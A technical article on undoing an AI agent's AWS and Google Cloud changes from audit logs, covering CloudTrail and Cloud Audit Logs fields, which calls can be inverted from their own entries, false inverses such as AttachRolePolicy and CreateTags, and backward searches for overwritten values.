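# Inverting logged cloud API calls to undo what an agent changed

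## What cloud audit logs record and what an undo needs

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud rent out computing over the internet. The virtual machines, storage, databases and networks they provide, and the permissions that govern them, are called resources. Customers control resources by sending requests to the provider's application programming interface (API). Each request, or API call, names an operation and supplies its arguments, for instance "create a firewall group with this name in this network". Both providers record these calls in an audit log, called CloudTrail on AWS and Cloud Audit Logs on Google Cloud. A log entry is the record of one call.

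AI agents now make such calls too. An agent is a program in which a language model picks the next action and ordinary software carries it out, and with cloud credentials it can do whatever those credentials allow. Some of its actions will be wrong, such as deleting a database that was still in use or opening a port that should have stayed shut, and somebody then has to put the resources back as they were. The audit log is the natural place to start because it already exists and lists the calls, but it may not contain enough information to reverse them. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, the logs are meant to help answer "who did what, where, and when?", and an undo also requires knowing what the resource looked like beforehand.

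### Management calls and data calls

An agent usually runs a command in the provider's command-line tool, runs a script that uses the provider's code library, or calls a tool on a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to language models, rather than writing a raw web request. All of these routes result in an API call to the provider. Google Cloud runs remote MCP servers for its own services and logs calls through them under a service name ending in "/mcp".

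Management calls create, configure or delete resources, such as by adding a subnet to a network or attaching a permission policy to a role. Data calls read or write what a resource stores, such as a file in a storage bucket or a row in a table. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* calls the corresponding log entries management events and data events. CloudTrail logs management events by default. It logs data events only if the customer switches them on and pays extra, since they often come in high volumes. The searchable event history in the AWS console goes back 90 days, according to AWS's *How do I use CloudTrail to track security group and resource changes*. It never includes data events, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*.

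Google Cloud divides its logs slightly differently. Its Admin Activity log covers calls that modify the configuration or metadata of resources, and customers cannot turn it off. Its Data Access log covers reads and writes of stored data as well as reads of configuration, and is off by default for every service except BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

These defaults limit what can be undone. Suppose an agent deletes ten thousand files from a bucket in S3, AWS's file store, and then deletes the empty bucket. On default settings, CloudTrail records the deletion of the bucket but not of the files. AWS's *WKLD.07*, an item of security guidance, recommends logging data events for buckets with sensitive or business-critical contents, but for detection and auditing, and an entry naming a deleted file does not bring the file back. The field definitions in Google Cloud's *AuditLog* state that the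 logged request and response should never include user-generated data such as file contents. Lost data has to come from backups or stored versions, though an audit log might help to restore configuration.

### One CloudTrail entry, field by field

AWS's *CloudTrail log file examples* includes an entry for a user named Nikki, who stops two EC2 instances (AWS's virtual machines) from the command line. The entry is a JSON object, which is a nested set of named fields. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* defines each field, and six of them matter most for an undo.

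`eventName` holds the operation, here `StopInstances`, and `eventSource` holds the service. Identifying the call requires both, because several AWS services use the same operation names.

The `requestParameters` field holds the arguments that the caller sent, here two instance identifiers and a `force` option set to false. Services share no common layout for this field, and each operation has its own parameters, so a program that reads them needs the API reference for that operation. CloudTrail omits the field when it exceeds a size limit, and some entries contain masked values.

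`responseElements` holds what the service sent back. It is null for read-only operations and for changes whose operation returns nothing, so a null value doesn't mean that nothing changed. In another of AWS's examples, a user adds a colleague to the `Admin` group and the field is null. In Nikki's entry, the field lists each machine's current state as "stopping" and its previous state as "running".

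`errorCode` appears when the request returned an error. Nikki's entry has none, but in a neighbouring example a user named Terry tries to update a nonexistent trail (a configuration that sets which events CloudTrail delivers and where), and the field contains `TrailNotFoundException`. According to AWS, some services report their errors in `responseElements` instead, so a program has to check both fields.

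The `readOnly` field is false for calls that write and true for calls that only read, such as `DescribeTrails`. The field is optional, and a 2019 log entry that AWS published for a new firewall rule lacks it, even though adding the rule was a write.

`resources` lists the resources that the call accessed, with their full AWS names, types and owning accounts. This field is also optional and is missing from Nikki's entry, so a program has to find the stopped machines' identifiers in the request or the response.

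AWS warns that CloudTrail log files are not an ordered trace of the calls, so an undo program has to sort the entries by `eventTime`, the time at which the request completed. AWS's sample entries give that time in whole seconds, which is too coarse to order several calls that an agent makes within the same second. Entries can also arrive late, or lack a field that CloudTrail supplies afterwards in an `addendum`, so an undo that begins a minute after the damage may be working from incomplete records.

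### One Google Cloud entry

Each Google audit log entry includes a timestamp, the name of the log, and a nested `AuditLog` object that describes the call. The sample entry in Google Cloud's *Understanding audit logs* records a change to an access policy, the list of who holds which role on a resource. App Engine, Google's service for hosting web applications, wrote the entry.

`methodName` corresponds to AWS's `eventName` and is `SetIamPolicy` here. `request` identifies the project and contains the policy the caller sent. `response` contains the resulting policy, in which one user holds a role that permits reading private logs. `status` is an empty object, which means the call succeeded. After a failure, it would contain a numeric code and a message.

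`metadata` holds any other information a service records about a call. The sample entry has no such field. It uses an older one, `serviceData`, which Google Cloud now marks as deprecated but several services still fill. Here, `serviceData` records the change as a difference, with one role added for one user. `SetIamPolicy` replaces the whole policy, and neither the request nor the response shows the previous one, but one can reconstruct it by removing the added grant from the new policy.

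Google's `AuditLog` object has no `readOnly` field. The log's name partly makes up for this, since configuration changes go to Admin Activity and reads go to Data Access. A long-running operation produces one entry when it starts and another when it completes, both with the same operation identifier. A program that treated these entries as separate changes would try to undo the same change twice. It would also need the second entry, because the first doesn't show whether the operation succeeded.

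Undoing an agent's calls requires identifying them first. Both providers log the identity whose credentials made the call, which is enough if the agent has its own credentials and nobody else uses them. If an engineer and an agent share an account, the main remaining clue is the user agent, a text label that the calling software sends about itself. Google Cloud's reference warns that this label is not authenticated. The current version of the reference also lists a new field, `callerAgent`, described as "Information set when the caller is an agent." The type has no subfields yet, so its presence could at most flag a call; it cannot identify the agent, the task or the session. The reference also does not define "agent", and Google Cloud uses "service agent" for the accounts under which its own services act. Until the field is better specified, filtering on it would be risky.

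### Redo information and undo information

Database designers faced the same problem decades ago, and their terms apply here. A database keeps a log of changes so that it can recover from a crash. Suppose a transaction lowers an account balance from 100 to 70. The new value, 70, is redo information, which lets the database repeat the change if the crash came before the value reached the disk. The old value, 100, is undo information, which lets the database reverse the change if the transaction never finished. Neither value can be worked out from the other, so a database that may need both redo and undo logs both values. A log record can also hold the operation "subtract 30", which the database can either repeat or reverse. The difference in Google's sample entry is of this type.

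A cloud resource's before-state is the set of values it held just before a call, and its after-state is the set of values it holds just after. An audit entry usually contains some or all of the after-state, because the caller had to send the new values and the log copies the request. The caller did not need to send the old values. Terry's failed update request had two parameters, the trail's name and the setting `isMultiRegionTrail` with the value true. If the trail had existed, the log would have contained the same parameters, which would have been enough to repeat the call but not to reverse it. The setting might already have been true, since people and agents also send values that are already in place, and an "undo" would then turn off a setting that the call had not turned on. A call that replaces a value without including the old one is an overwrite.

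Some log entries do include the previous state. Nikki's entry shows it for each machine because the operation returns it in its response, which CloudTrail logged. Google's log format also has a field for original values, `resourceOriginalState`, which services fill in for some changes.

The information needed to undo a call depends on what the call does. Undoing a creation takes almost no information about the earlier state, because a successful creation implies that the resource did not exist before. Undoing a deletion takes the full earlier state of the resource, which the request may not include. For example, a request to delete a firewall group needs only the group's identifier, but restoring the group requires all its rules.

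An inverse call returns the changed resource to its before-state. A compensating call makes up for a change without restoring the exact before-state. If an agent deletes a firewall group and an engineer creates another with the same name and rules, the new group does the same job but has a different identifier, so creating it compensates for the deletion rather than inverting it. Whether a call is an inverse depends on which values one counts. Starting Nikki's machines again with `StartInstances` returns their logged state to "running", so the call is an inverse for that value, but it does not restore what the programs on those machines held in memory.

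### Which entries to discard first

A program that builds an undo from the log should first discard read-only calls, since they leave nothing to reverse. These calls can be numerous, because an agent tends to list and inspect resources before and after it changes them, and CloudTrail counts reads of configuration among its management events.

Failed calls are the more dangerous ones to leave in. Inverting Terry's call would at worst send a second request to a trail that does not exist, but inverting a failed creation can do real harm. AWS's *CreateSecurityGroup* specifies that security groups, which are EC2's firewall groups, must have unique names within a virtual private cloud (VPC), a customer's isolated network inside AWS. Suppose an agent tries to create a group called `web` where one already exists. The call fails and changes nothing, but the log still records the operation `CreateSecurityGroup`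 and the name `web`. AWS allows deletion by name in an account's default VPC, so a program that ignored the error and tried to undo the call there would try to delete the group that existed before the agent arrived.

Many EC2 operations accept a `DryRun` option, which makes AWS check whether the caller has permission without carrying out the operation. AWS returns an error, `DryRunOperation`, even when the caller has permission. Dry runs change nothing, so the error check should exclude their log entries along with those of real failures.

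### A complete case: CreateSecurityGroup

Creating a security group is one of the easiest changes to undo. *New Security Group*, a documentation page from the workflow automation vendor BlinkOps, reproduces a full CloudTrail entry from November 2022, with identifiers that look scrambled. Only a few parts of the entry matter for an undo.

| Field | Value in the entry | Use in the undo |
|---|---|---|
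| `eventName` | `CreateSecurityGroup` | Determines the inverse operation |
| `readOnly` | false | Keeps the entry in |
| `errorCode` | absent | Keeps the entry in |
| `awsRegion` | `eu-west-1` | Region for the inverse call |
| `requestParameters` | group name, description, `vpcId` | None |
| `responseElements.groupId` | `sg-0423a47204af9ed2s` | Argument of the inverse call |

The entry passes both filters, and its response also contains a `_return` value of true, which confirms that the creation succeeded. The next step draws on knowledge from outside the log. Nothing in the entry links `CreateSecurityGroup` to its opposite; a person or a program has to know from the API reference that the opposite is `DeleteSecurityGroup` and that it accepts a parameter called `GroupId`. The value for that parameter is in the response. The finished call is short:

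```
DeleteSecurityGroup
    region:   eu-west-1
    GroupId:  sg-0423a47204af9ed2s
```

The request parameters don't include the group's identifier, because AWS chose it while carrying out the call. The program can't rely on the group's name instead, since AWS's *DeleteSecurityGroup* requires the identifier for any group outside the default VPC. If the log entry lacked the response, the program would have to search the account for a group with the right name, which would be reliable only if nobody had renamed or replaced anything in the meantime.

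The caller needs permission to delete security groups, which the agent's own credentials may not include. A dry run of the deletion will test for that permission. If the real call succeeds, it deletes the group and undoes this one creation.

The inverse call may not succeed at once. The group in the entry is named `launch-wizard-8`, the kind of name the AWS console gives to a group it creates while a user is launching a virtual machine. If the launch went ahead, a machine was probably using the group moments later. AWS does not allow a group to be deleted while it is in use, so the call fails with the error `DependencyViolation`. The call is still the correct inverse, but it can succeed only after the machine is gone or uses a different group.

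## Which calls can be inverted from their own log entry

A log entry is enough to invert a call if only one before-state fits the entry. That was true of the entry used to construct a call to delete `launch-wizard-8`, but for many operations several before-states fit. Anyone can work out how many fit from the operation's API reference, before an agent makes any calls.

### The two-before-states test

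Let s be the state of a resource before a call, a the operation and p the request parameters. The call moves the resource to an after-state T(s, a, p) and produces a log entry L(s, a, p). No program can compute an inverse from that entry if there are two before-states s₁ and s₂, with s₁ ≠ s₂, for which

```
T(s₁, a, p) = T(s₂, a, p)      same after-state
L(s₁, a, p) = L(s₂, a, p)      same log entry
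```

The resource could have been in either of two states before the call, and the call would have left the same settings and the same log entry in both cases.

An undo program can read only the log entry and the resource's current state. If both are the same in the two cases, the program sends the same calls and leaves the resource in the same end state. That state can't equal both s₁ and s₂, so the program is wrong in at least one case.

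The comparison excludes fields such as the timestamp and request ID, which change with every call and don't depend on the resource. It also excludes any value that nobody wants to restore.

Whether a call can be inverted depends on the state after the call as much as on its log entry. Suppose an agent adds a rule for port 443 to a firewall group. The entry would be the same whether the group already held one rule or fifty, but the after-states would differ because the call leaves the existing rules in place. Removing the new rule is therefore the right inverse in either case, even though the log doesn't list the other rules.

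Passing the test does not guarantee an inverse. Google Cloud's log format can include an etag, an opaque value that identifies one version of a resource. If an entry held the etag of the version before the call, different before-states would produce different entries. The call would then pass the test, even though nobody can recover the earlier settings from an etag.

AWS's list of CloudTrail fields includes no general field for old values. An AWS call can therefore be inverted from its own log entry only if the request or response determines the earlier state. The log entries below are illustrations with invented identifiers and only the relevant fields, except for one firewall entry that AWS published.

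### Creations

An agent creates a volume, which is a virtual disk that EC2 machines can use:

```
eventName:          CreateVolume
requestParameters:  size 100, zone eu-west-1a
responseElements:   volumeId vol-0aa1

inverse:            DeleteVolume(VolumeId = vol-0aa1)
```

Every before-state that fits this entry lacks the volume `vol-0aa1`, because AWS generated that identifier during the call. The entry passes.

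The inverse exactly restores the state before the call, which may not be the state an operator wants. If a colleague has stored a week of work on the disk since then, `DeleteVolume` destroys that work too, and the log entry for the disk's creation has no record of it.

### Paired calls

Many operations come in pairs that make and break a link, such as attaching a disk to a machine and detaching it. `AttachVolume` takes the disk, the machine and a device name, so its request alone gives the arguments for `DetachVolume`. The opposite direction is less obvious, because a caller can detach a disk by giving only the disk's identifier:

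```
eventName:          DetachVolume
requestParameters:  volumeId vol-0aa1
responseElements:   volumeId vol-0aa1, instanceId i-0bb2,
                    device /dev/sdf, status detaching

inverse:            AttachVolume(VolumeId = vol-0aa1,
                                 InstanceId = i-0bb2,
                                 Device = /dev/sdf)
```

The request alone would fail the test, because the disk could have been on any machine in the same zone. The response contains the machine and the device name, so the entry would have been different if the disk had been on machine `i-0cc3`.

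Firewall rules have a similar pair, authorize and revoke. In a sample entry from 2019, AWS shows a user opening port 998 of a security group to one address:

```
eventName:          AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress
requestParameters:  groupId sg-123456789, ipProtocol tcp,
                    fromPort 998, toPort 998,
                    cidrIp 192.168.0.0/32
responseElements:   _return true

inverse:            RevokeSecurityGroupIngress with the same values
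```

The request contains the whole rule. EC2 rejects duplicate rules, so if the call succeeded, the group did not have this rule before.

AWS published a design that automates this inverse. A monitoring service detects a new inbound rule and starts a small program. Working from the event that reports the change, the program checks whether the security group is on a watch list, removes the rule and emails the owner about who made the change.

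An undo program can fail if it copies the logged values straight into the revoke call. When a caller revokes a rule by its properties, the values must match the stored rule exactly, according to AWS's *RevokeSecurityGroupIngress*. But AWS converts address ranges to a standard form before storing them, so a request for 203.0.113.77/24 creates a rule for 203.0.113.0/24. The undo program should make the same conversion or use the rule's identifier. Every rule now has one, and the authorize call returns it.

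### One firewall rule, several ways to remove it

Rule identifiers made revocation more convenient and, at first sight, harder to undo. A caller can now send either of two requests to close the same port:

```
RevokeSecurityGroupIngress
    groupId sg-0dd4, ipProtocol tcp, fromPort 22, toPort 22,
    cidrIp 203.0.113.4/32

RevokeSecurityGroupIngress
    groupId sg-0dd4, securityGroupRuleId sgr-0ee5
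```

Both calls do the same thing to the firewall, but only the longer one can be inverted from its request. That request contains nearly everything that the inverse, `AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress`, needs, though it may lack the rule's description, which AWS lets the caller omit. The shorter request identifies the rule only by its ID, `sgr-0ee5`. The rule might have admitted a single office address on port 22 or the whole internet on every port, and it can no longer be looked up in the group because the call removed it.

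The response now supplies most of this missing information. The current reference page, in both AWS's global documentation and the edition for its China regions, lists a response field, `revokedSecurityGroupRuleSet`, that contains details of the rules the call removed. AWS's *RevokedSecurityGroupRule* lists these details as the protocol, ports, traffic source, direction, description, and the identifiers of the group and the rule. With these values in the entry, a revocation by identifier passes the test for everything that determines which traffic the rule admitted.

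An older copy of AWS's reference page lacks this field, so AWS added it later. Archived entries from before that change contain the rule only if the caller specified it in full.

It is slightly less certain that CloudTrail logs the field. AWS defines the logged `responseElements` as the response elements documented in each service's API reference, which implies that it does. Elastic, a security software company, tells analysts in its alert investigation guide *AWS EC2 Security Group Configuration Change* to look for the changed rules under `securityGroupRuleSet` in the logged response. The authorize call returns a field of that name, so the guide is only indirect evidence. It shows that CloudTrail logs rule details from a response, but not that it logs those of a revocation. Revoking one test rule by its identifier and reading the resulting entry would show whether the field is logged.

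Even a complete response omits any tags on the rule, which are labels that customers attach to resources. If the rule admitted traffic from another security group, the response includes that group's identifier but not the account that owns it, which an undo may need when the group belongs to a different customer account. The restored rule also gets a new identifier, so the call is an inverse only if that difference is ignored.

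When AWS introduced security group rule identifiers, it also added `ModifySecurityGroupRules`, which changes a rule in place. A request that uses it to narrow a rule from all addresses to one includes the rule's identifier and new version, but not the old address range. Revoking the old rule and authorizing the new one would leave both versions in the log.

### Deletions that restate the full value

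Route 53 is AWS's service for the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as www.example.com into network addresses. It stores each answer as a resource record set, which callers change through a single operation, `ChangeResourceRecordSets`. Each request contains a list of changes, and the action for each change is `CREATE`, `DELETE` or `UPSERT`.

According to AWS's *ChangeResourceRecordSets*, a `DELETE` must specify all the values that the caller specified when creating the record. An entry for one therefore looks like this:

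```
eventName:          ChangeResourceRecordSets
requestParameters:  hostedZoneId Z0FF6
                    action DELETE, name test.example.com,
                    type A, ttl 300, value 192.0.2.3
responseElements:   changeInfo (id, status, submittedAt)

inverse:            the same request with action CREATE
```

The request alone is enough to undo the deletion, because Route 53 deletes a record only if the values in the request match it. If the record had pointed to 192.0.2.9, this `DELETE` would have failed, so its success confirms that the request contains the values the record held. If a record receives a weighted share of the traffic or depends on a health check, its `DELETE` request includes those settings too. The response contains only an identifier and a status for tracking the change as it spreads to Route 53's servers, neither of which helps with an undo.

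Route 53 makes either all the changes in the list or none of them. If the log entry shows that the call succeeded, an undo program can assume every change was made. It can also send the inverse changes as one list, so that the records are all restored together.

A caller can also delete the same kind of record without restating it. Route 53 can generate records from a stored routing configuration called a traffic policy, and each use of a policy is a traffic policy instance. For records created this way, AWS's *API Change* directs callers to delete the instance with `DeleteTrafficPolicyInstance`, and Route 53 then removes the record automatically. That request contains the instance's identifier but none of the record's values.

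### Overwrites

AWS's code examples include a change to the address of test.example.com, from 192.0.2.3 to 192.0.2.1. With the third action, `UPSERT`, a caller can make that change without mentioning the old address:

```
requestParameters:  hostedZoneId Z0FF6
                    action UPSERT, name test.example.com,
                    type A, ttl 300, value 192.0.2.1

inverse:            none computable from this entry
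```

`UPSERT` creates the record if it does not exist and updates it if it does. The resulting record and log entry are the same whether the record previously pointed to 192.0.2.3, pointed to another address, or did not exist. But undoing the call requires a `DELETE` if the agent created the record, and another `UPSERT` with the old address if the agent updated it.

The caller could instead have sent two changes in one list:

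```
requestParameters:  hostedZoneId Z0FF6
                    action DELETE, name test.example.com,
                    type A, ttl 300, value 192.0.2.3
                    action CREATE, name test.example.com,
                    type A, ttl 300, value 192.0.2.1

inverse:            DELETE the record with 192.0.2.1,
                    CREATE the record with 192.0.2.3
```

The result for anyone looking up the name is the same, and this entry passes the test. The paired form has a second advantage for an operator supervising an agent. If the agent is mistaken about the current address, the `DELETE` fails, Route 53 cancels the whole list and the record stays as it was. `UPSERT` would have replaced the unexpected value without any error. The paired form requires the agent to read the record first, but this is little extra work, and a team that writes tools for agents could reasonably offer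 them only that form.

Most overwrites offer no such choice. S3 buckets can have a policy, a document that sets out who may do what with the bucket's contents, and `PutBucketPolicy` replaces the whole document:

```
eventName:          PutBucketPolicy
requestParameters:  bucketName reports
                    bucketPolicy (allow anyone to read objects)
responseElements:   null

inverse:            none computable from this entry
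```

Before the logged `PutBucketPolicy` call, the bucket may have had no policy, in which case the inverse is `DeleteBucketPolicy`. If it had a policy that let one partner company read the files, the inverse is another `PutBucketPolicy` with that earlier policy. If it already had exactly the policy in the logged call, no undo is needed.

Small edits have the same problem, though less obviously. If an agent adds one statement to a policy of ten, it has to send all eleven. The entry then contains every statement of the old policy but doesn't mark which statement is new, so a program can't tell which one to remove. Google's sample `SetIamPolicy` entry avoided this because App Engine logged the difference alongside the new policy. Restoring an AWS bucket policy requires finding the old document elsewhere, such as in the entry for the previous `PutBucketPolicy`.

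### Deletions that name only an identifier

A route table is a list that determines where network traffic goes. Each route in it pairs a destination, which is a range of addresses, with a target, which is the gateway or other device that should receive the traffic. No two routes in a table can have the same destination, so a caller who wants to delete a route gives the table and the destination and nothing more:

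```
eventName:          DeleteRoute
requestParameters:  routeTableId rtb-0ab7,
                    destinationCidrBlock 0.0.0.0/0
responseElements:   _return true

inverse:            CreateRoute(RouteTableId = rtb-0ab7,
                                DestinationCidrBlock = 0.0.0.0/0,
                                target = ?)
```

The range 0.0.0.0/0 covers every address, so this was the table's default route. Let s₁ be the table with that route pointing to an internet gateway, which carries connections in both directions. Let s₂ be the same table with the route pointing to a NAT gateway, which lets machines open connections to the internet but does not accept connections from it. The call removes the route in both cases and produces identical log entries.

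Both earlier states are ordinary, and guessing between them could do damage. If the route had pointed to a NAT gateway, restoring it with an internet gateway would cut off internet access for machines that have only private addresses. Machines with public addresses might become reachable from outside if their firewall rules allowed it. Without the target, an undo program should report the missing value instead of building the call.

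A call to `CreateRoute` must include the route's target, but the call that deletes the route doesn't, so only the creation can be inverted from its own log entry. The same is true of firewall groups. Route 53 is unusual because it requires the full description for a deletion as well. If a deletion also destroys data, as `DeleteVolume` does, even a full description would only let you recreate an empty disk.

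### False inverses

The most harmful mistakes come from calls that seem to have a simple opposite. On AWS, a role is an identity that people or programs can take on, with permissions that come from the policies attached to it. An agent attaches a policy that allows reading from S3:

```
eventName:          AttachRolePolicy
requestParameters:  roleName billing-job,
                    policyArn arn:aws:iam::aws:policy/AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess
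responseElements:   null

tempting inverse:   DetachRolePolicy with the same values
```

`AttachRolePolicy` succeeds even when the role already has the policy. The call then changes nothing, and inverting it removes access that the agent never granted. If the billing job had depended on that access for two years, the undo would break it. The filters that discard reads and failures don't remove this entry, because it records a successful write call.

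A call is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The test shows why these calls are hard to invert. Let s₁ be a before-state that the call changes, and let s₂ = T(s₁, a, p) be the result. Repeating the call leaves s₂ unchanged, so T(s₂, a, p) = s₂. The call therefore produces the same after-state from two different before-states, s₁ and s₂, and it can be inverted from its log entry only if the entry for the first call differs from the entry for the repeat.

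For some operations, the log entry shows whether the call changed anything. `StopInstances` is idempotent, but its entry records the machine's previous state, which would be "stopped" instead of "running" if the machine had already stopped. `AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress` returns an error if the rule already exists. `DetachRolePolicy` fails if the role does not have the policy, so `AttachRolePolicy` correctly reverses a successful detachment. A successful `AttachRolePolicy` call can't be reliably inverted from its entry, which doesn't show whether the role already had the policy.

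When a log entry shows that an agent attached a policy to a role but not whether the role already had it, a program has no safe default for undoing the call. Detaching the policy may break a working system, and leaving it attached may preserve access the agent should not have granted. The program has to find out whether the role had the policy before the call, or leave the decision to a person.

`CreateTags` belongs with the overwrites despite its name, because it adds a tag to an EC2 resource but replaces the value if the resource already has a tag with the same key. If an agent changes a machine's `environment` tag from `production` to `test`, the log entry contains the key and the new value, exactly as it would if the machine had had no such tag. A program that chose `DeleteTags` as the inverse because of the word "create" would remove the tag instead of restoring `production`. Many companies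 use tags to decide which machines to back up or to shut down at night, so the machine could stop being backed up.

Bucket creation in S3 is an exception among creation calls, because a success response doesn't always mean that a bucket was created. In most AWS regions, trying to create a bucket that the caller already owns returns an error, but in the Northern Virginia region it returns success, for compatibility with old software. An undo there might try to delete a bucket that existed before the agent made the call. S3 deletes only empty buckets, so a bucket with files in it would remain.

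Revocations can also succeed without removing anything. In an account's default network, if the rule in the request does not match any existing rule, AWS returns no error and lists the unmatched rule in a response field called `unknownIpPermissionSet`. In any other network, the same request fails with `InvalidPermission.NotFound`. Suppose an agent in the default network tries to revoke a rule that opens port 22 to the internet, but no such rule exists. An undo program that read only the request would create that rule and open the port. If CloudTrail logged the response, the log entry shows which rules were revoked, and the program should re-create only those.

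### The same calls on Google Compute Engine

Compute Engine is Google Cloud's service for virtual machines and their networks. Its methods use a small set of verbs, among them insert, patch and delete, and one firewall rule is enough to show how each fares. An agent first creates the rule:

```
methodName:    v1.compute.firewalls.insert
resourceName:  projects/shop/global/firewalls/allow-web
request:       name allow-web, network default,
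               tcp 443, sourceRanges 10.0.0.0/8

inverse:       firewalls.delete(project = shop,
                                firewall = allow-web)
```

Callers choose the names of Compute Engine resources, and two firewall rules in a project cannot share a name. The request therefore contains the argument for the inverse, whereas with `CreateSecurityGroup` the program had to find an identifier in the response. A second insert under the same name fails, so success again shows that the rule did not exist before. But if somebody has since deleted `allow-web` and created a different rule with the same name, the inverse would delete the newer rule.

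Next the agent widens the rule to the whole internet:

```
methodName:    v1.compute.firewalls.patch
resourceName:  projects/shop/global/firewalls/allow-web
request:       sourceRanges 0.0.0.0/0

inverse:       firewalls.patch(sourceRanges = ?)
```

A patch changes only the fields in the request. The live rule still has the port and the network, so only the old list of address ranges is missing. The patch replaces the whole list, so if the agent had added one range to a list of five, the request would have contained all six without marking the new one. A bucket policy that gained a statement presents the same difficulty.

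Finally the agent deletes the rule:

```
methodName:    v1.compute.firewalls.delete
resourceName:  projects/shop/global/firewalls/allow-web
request:       (no settings)

inverse:       firewalls.insert(name = allow-web, everything else = ?)
```

The log entry for deleting a firewall rule by name holds less information than the entry for AWS's `DeleteRoute`, whose request must at least include the destination. Deleting any two rules named `allow-web` would log the same request, regardless of which ports they opened or to whom.

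Google's log format allows a better outcome in the last two cases. Google Cloud defines `resourceOriginalState` as containing, in general, all changed fields that do not already appear elsewhere in the entry. A patch or delete entry would pass the test if the service filled in that field properly, so the result depends on what each service writes there.

The table gives the result for each kind of call, with paired calls divided according to what a repeated call does.

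| Kind of call | Examples | What the entry supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | `CreateVolume`, `firewalls.insert` | Identifier or name of the new resource | Nothing, if a repeat would fail or create a separate resource |
| Attach or authorize, with an error on a repeat | `AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress` | The whole link or rule | Nothing |
| Attach, with success on a repeat | `AttachRolePolicy` | Both ends of the link | Whether the link already existed |
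| Detach or revoke | `DetachVolume`, `RevokeSecurityGroupIngress` | The old link or rule, from the request or the response | A firewall rule's tags; in older entries, the whole rule if the request gave only its identifier |
| Deletion that restates the value | Route 53 `DELETE` | Every value of the record | Nothing |
| Overwrite | `PutBucketPolicy`, Route 53 `UPSERT`, `CreateTags`, `firewalls.patch` | The new value | The old value, and often whether there was one |
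| Deletion by identifier | `DeleteRoute`, `firewalls.delete` | Which resource the call removed | Its settings, such as a route's target |

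## Finding overwritten values in earlier entries and before-state fields

When an agent changes a DNS record with `UPSERT`, the log entry gives only the new address. If the log also covers the call that set the old address, an undo program can find that address by searching backwards from the agent's call. On Google Cloud, it can also check a few fields in the agent's own entry, where some services record the old value or the difference between the old and new values.

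### The backward search

The program searches for one attribute at a time because different calls may have set different attributes. An attribute is a single setting of a resource, such as a firewall rule's list of ports. For each attribute the agent overwrote, the program takes the value from the last successful earlier write. If nobody had changed the attribute since the resource was created, the program takes the value from the creation call. If that call left the attribute out, the resource started with the provider's default, so the program uses the default that the provider documented when the resource was created.

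```
for each attribute x that the agent changed:
    start at the agent's first successful write to x
    go back through earlier successful writes to the resource:
        the call set x                      -> use that value
        the call removed x                  -> x was absent
        the call created the resource
            without setting x               -> use the default of that date
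    no entries left                         -> unknown
```

The search has to work backward from the agent's first write to a setting, because the agent may change the setting several times and every value from that write on is the agent's. It also has to stop at the call that created the resource, because older entries under a reused name may describe a different resource. Google's log format has a `uid` field that would distinguish the two resources if the service filled it in.

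The following entries, shortened and invented, cover one Compute Engine firewall rule called `allow-admin`:

```
3 March        firewalls.insert   network default, tcp 22,
                                  sourceRanges 10.0.0.0/8
14 May         firewalls.patch    sourceRanges 10.20.0.0/16
9 June         firewalls.patch    sourceRanges 192.0.2.0/24
                                  status: permission denied
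21 September   firewalls.patch    sourceRanges 0.0.0.0/0,
   (agent)                        tcp 22 and 3389, priority 10
```

The agent changed three attributes. For the address ranges, the program skips the June call because it failed, and takes 10.20.0.0/16 from May. The May patch did not mention ports, so it left them alone, and the program goes back to the creation call and finds port 22. No earlier call set a priority. Compute Engine's default is 1000, which completes the inverse:

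```
firewalls.patch(firewall = allow-admin,
                sourceRanges = 10.20.0.0/16,
                allowed = tcp 22,
                priority = 1000)
```

The network is missing from this call because the agent didn't change it. If the program had copied the March settings, the rule would have admitted all of 10.0.0.0/8, a much wider range than it allowed in September.

In a real log, most of these calls would have two entries each, because Compute Engine runs them as long-running operations. Google Cloud marks the starting entry with `operation.first` and the completing entry with `operation.last`. An operation that fails or completes immediately has a single entry with both marks. The program can't always rely on these marks, because some services leave out the `operation` field when an operation fails.

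A response can include an attribute's value even if the call didn't change it. CloudTrail's `UpdateTrail` operation, for example, returns the trail's configuration, including `isMultiRegionTrail`. Suppose Terry's trail had existed and a colleague had changed its storage bucket in May. The response to that call would show whether the trail covered all regions at that point, and the search could stop there.

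An undo program that restores a default needs the one that applied when the resource was created, because providers change their defaults. In April 2023, AWS began to block public access on new S3 buckets by default. A bucket created in 2021 without an explicit setting did not have that block. If the program applied the default in today's documentation, it would block public access to the bucket and could break a website that serves its files from there.

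Logs may be retained for too short a time for the search through earlier entries to reach the overwritten value. AWS Config and Google's Cloud Asset Inventory are other sources of before-state. Cloud Asset Inventory provides snapshots of resource metadata and access policies, according to the client documentation that Debian distributes.

### When the search is sound

Log entries mostly hold redo information, so a program could rebuild the before-state by replaying every write in order from the creation call. The backward search is a shortcut to the same result and is correct under the same conditions. The log must contain every write since the resource was created, or at least since the write that supplies the value. The program must know whether each operation replaces existing settings or merges new ones into them. The provider must not have changed the resource without logging it, and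 the entries must not contain masked values.

If an entry is missing from the history, the search can return an outdated value that looks current. Suppose an engineer narrows a bucket policy at 14:00, an agent replaces the policy at 14:05, and the undo starts at 14:10. If CloudTrail doesn't deliver the engineer's entry until 14:30, the search misses it and finds an older policy from March. Restoring that policy gives access back to anyone the engineer had just shut out.

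AWS labels late entries `DELIVERY_DELAY`, or `SERVICE_OUTAGE` if the service couldn't log events, a case AWS calls exceptionally rare. The label `UPDATED_DATA` marks a correction and includes the original entry's identifier. The program has to apply corrections before it searches. If an entry is only late, the program will find it by searching again an hour later.

Other gaps are permanent. Audit logs from Google Workspace, Google's office suite, can be sent to Google Cloud. If a customer turns off this data sharing, new Workspace events stop arriving there, according to Google Cloud's *Audit logs for Google Workspace*. A search that relied on the Google Cloud copy would miss those events without revealing the gap.

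An undo program that mistakes a replacement for a merge can bring back a value that somebody had deliberately removed. S3's `PutBucketTagging` replaces all of a bucket's tags, whereas EC2's `CreateTags` leaves tags with other keys alone. Suppose a bucket received the tags `team=billing` and `environment=production` in March. In May, somebody sent `PutBucketTagging` with only `team=payments`, which removed the `environment` tag. In September, an agent used the same call to set `team=payments` and `environment=test`. The correct undo restores only `team=payments`. A program that treated the May call as a merge would also restore `environment=production` from March.

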